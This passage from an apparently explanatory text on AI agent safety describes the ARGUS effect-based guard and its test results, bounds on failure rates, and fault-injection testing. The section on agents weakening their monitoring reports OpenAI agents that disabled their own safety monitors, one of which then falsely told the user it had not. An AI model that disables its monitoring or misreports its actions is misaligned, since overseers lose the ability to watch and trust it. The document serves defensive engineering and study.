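The same researchers propose ARGUS, a system that attaches each protective duty to an effect instead of to a step in the agent's plan. For example, a rule might require that an exact copy of a file exist somewhere else before the file can be changed. The agent can make that copy with the usual backup tool or any other program, but it can't change the file until the copy exists.

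Let *O*(*a*, *s*) be the set of conditions that action *a* must meet when the system is in state *s*. ARGUS works out which of them are still unmet:

*U* = {*o* ∈ *O*(*a*, *s*) : there is no valid evidence for *o*}

The action may go ahead only if *U* is empty. The agent's plan doesn't appear in this formula, so a new plan can't remove a condition. ARGUS applies the rule in three stages:

1. **Keep track of evidence.** Calling a scanner doesn't count as evidence, but a completed scan does. ARGUS ties the result to the exact contents of the file, so editing the file afterwards makes the scan invalid.
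2. **Try out the new plan.** If the agent proposes another route, ARGUS runs it on a disposable copy. Copying a file and then editing it passes. Editing it and then copying it fails, although both plans contain the same two steps and produce a backup file.
3. **Check again at the moment of action.** The file or the agent's permissions may have changed since the trial, so ARGUS repeats the check immediately before each effect.

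Ma and colleagues tested ARGUS in 864 runs with four models, and half of the runs had faults in the protective step. There were 97 losses of protection in the 288 unguarded runs and none in the 576 guarded runs.

Blocking alone often left the task unfinished. When the protective step failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with a gate that simply refused, and 21 of 33 when ARGUS also explained which condition was missing and how to meet it. For DeepSeek Flash, completions rose from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Like an honest exit, this guidance gives a blocked agent something useful to do. Trying out plans contributed less, since only 23 plans passed that stage in the whole experiment.

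The last check matters most when someone withdraws a permission partway through a task. In 112 scripted cases where the agent's authority had changed, expired or become impossible to confirm, a version of ARGUS that relied on the earlier approval let every action through, while a version that checked the current permission stopped them all.

ARGUS protects only the tools that pass through it. For example, a rule about effects would have stopped the Prisma reset of July 2026 only if it had been enforced at the database itself. In the five-tool example, the gate has to be where all five routes meet. For a database, that is the account's permissions, and for a hosting company, it is the interface that carries out deletions.

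### What 576 clean runs prove

A test without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If a guard fails in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 576 runs, the bound is 0.5%.

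That figure is probably too optimistic. Half of the guarded runs had no injected fault. The guard also had nothing to stop when an agent behaved well, and in the unguarded runs agents lost the protection only about a third of the time. At that rate, the 576 runs would have tested the guard about 194 times. Runs of the same task also aren't fully independent, because a mistake in the rule for one task could affect every run of that task.

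| What counts as one independent trial | Trials | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each guarded run | 576 | 0.5% |
| Each guarded run with an injected fault | 288 | 1.0% |
| Each run in which the guard was needed (estimate) | 194 | 1.5% |
| Each pairing of a model and a task | 48 | 6% |
| Each task | 12 | 22% |

The last row is pessimistic, but it is the relevant one for a team asking whether the guard would work on a thirteenth task. Ma and colleagues write that a correctly built gate should lose nothing in such a test, and that the result isn't evidence that the gate covers everything in a real deployment.

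Each row applies only to the faults and agents tested. The bound assumes that the failure rate *p* is fixed, but a stronger agent, or one guided by an attacker, may find a route that the test never tried, where the failure rate could be 100%.

One failure in *n* runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If the team then repairs the guard, it has a new system and has to restart the count from zero to claim 3/*n*.

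### Agents that weakened their monitoring

A tripwire or monitor is useful only while it is running, and agents sometimes have enough access to stop it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October 2026 in which OpenAI's agents weakened internal safety monitoring during coding work. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the monitoring, but they interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken it. One then falsely told the user that it had not done so.

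The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI has no "satisfying explanation" yet for why the agents did this. OpenAI says it could be "benign" over-persistence, with agents following instructions too eagerly, but it hasn't ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring and is developing tests for one. It had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

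The cause matters a great deal for deciding how far to trust the model, but the first repairs are the same either way. The agent's account shouldn't have permission to change its own monitoring. A program outside the agent's reach should also check that the monitor is still reporting, and pause the agent when it isn't. Otherwise, a disabled monitor looks the same as one with nothing to report. In ARGUS's terms, working monitoring would become another condition for every consequential action.

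### Rehearsing a failure path

A team can find these gaps early through fault injection. Many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out, and injecting them makes them repeatable. Otherwise, the team learns how the failure path behaves only when it is needed, as happened with Oroville's emergency spillway. Netflix popularized chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately causing failures in running systems, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the idea to agents.

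Testers usually inject faults through a small program placed between the agent and its tools. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes one that changes a tool's reply and then compares the run with a fault-free one. The program in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can also interfere with calls to the model and messages between agents. It marks every injected fault in the run's record so that nobody later mistakes it for a real one. The mark should be hidden from the agent, which might otherwise recognize the test.

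Teams should inject bad data as well as errors. AgentCheck's five agent setups passed about 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only about 48% when a tool returned faulty data. Those setups used fairly small or old models, but *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) concludes that larger models aren't more fault-tolerant. Testing only crashes will therefore make a system look safer than it is. Past incidents are a good source of realistic faults, as in Paul and Nandy's study of 150 incidents. OpenAI also built new tests from its long-running model's failures before restoring limited access.

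For the database repair, a first set of rehearsals on a disposable copy might look like this:

| What to break | Where the failure should end | What to record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The backup command returns an error | The database refuses the drop, and the agent reports why | Whether any drop got through, by any tool |
| The backup reports success but the file is empty | A check on the file blocks the drop | Whether anything detected the empty file, and when |
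| The program that checks tool calls times out | The scaffold refuses further changes | How many calls ran unchecked |
| The reviewer doesn't answer | The request expires as a refusal | What state the database was left in |
| The monitor stops reporting | An outside program pauses the agent | Seconds until the last tool call |

Teams should run each task with and without the fault. Many agents in Ma and colleagues' study ignored the safeguards even without a fault. If the researchers had skipped the runs without faults, they might have blamed the faults for every unprotected run.

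Teams should also count completed tasks separately from tasks completed with the protection in place. In the unguarded ARGUS runs with faults, Qwen Plus completed 30 of 36 tasks, but only 7 of them safely. An agent that stops because no safe route remains should count as a success, or the team will reward agents for working around the protection. Teams must take their evidence from the database, the files and the outgoing messages, not from the agent's own report.

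It also matters when an agent gathers evidence. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,191 tests with injected faults on simulated shop and airline tasks. In one fault, a tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it hasn't. Some agents look up the reservation before reporting to the customer, some look it up afterwards and some never do.

In 44 runs, an agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the information in only 17 of these runs. In the other 27 it arrived later, so those agents had not ignored it when they first acted. An agent that acts against evidence it already has needs a gate, while one that looks too late needs a check that runs earlier. He et al. also found that automated analysis of the transcripts was unreliable at locating the first mistake, so the scaffold should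 record when each piece of evidence arrives.

By the 3/*n* rule, showing that each of the five faults in the table leads to harm less than 1% of the time takes about 300 clean runs per fault, or 1,500 in total. If each run takes five minutes and 50 run at once, the full set takes two and a half hours. The tasks should vary as much as possible, because 300 repetitions of one task give little evidence about any other.

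People need rehearsals as well, and stock exchanges again provide a model. In a 2022 filing published by the SEC, the US markets regulator, an exchange proposed rules that would require it to join every industry-wide test of the market's circuit breakers. Firms in the test would have to report if they couldn't process the test messages. After a real halt, the exchanges would have to write a joint report with an analysis and recommendations.

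A company could test its agents' stop procedure in the same way, by triggering it on an ordinary working day without warning the person on call. It would learn how long that person took to respond, whether any credential still worked after the stop, and whether anyone knew how to restart the agents safely. It could then repeat the drill with several hundred requests arriving at once.
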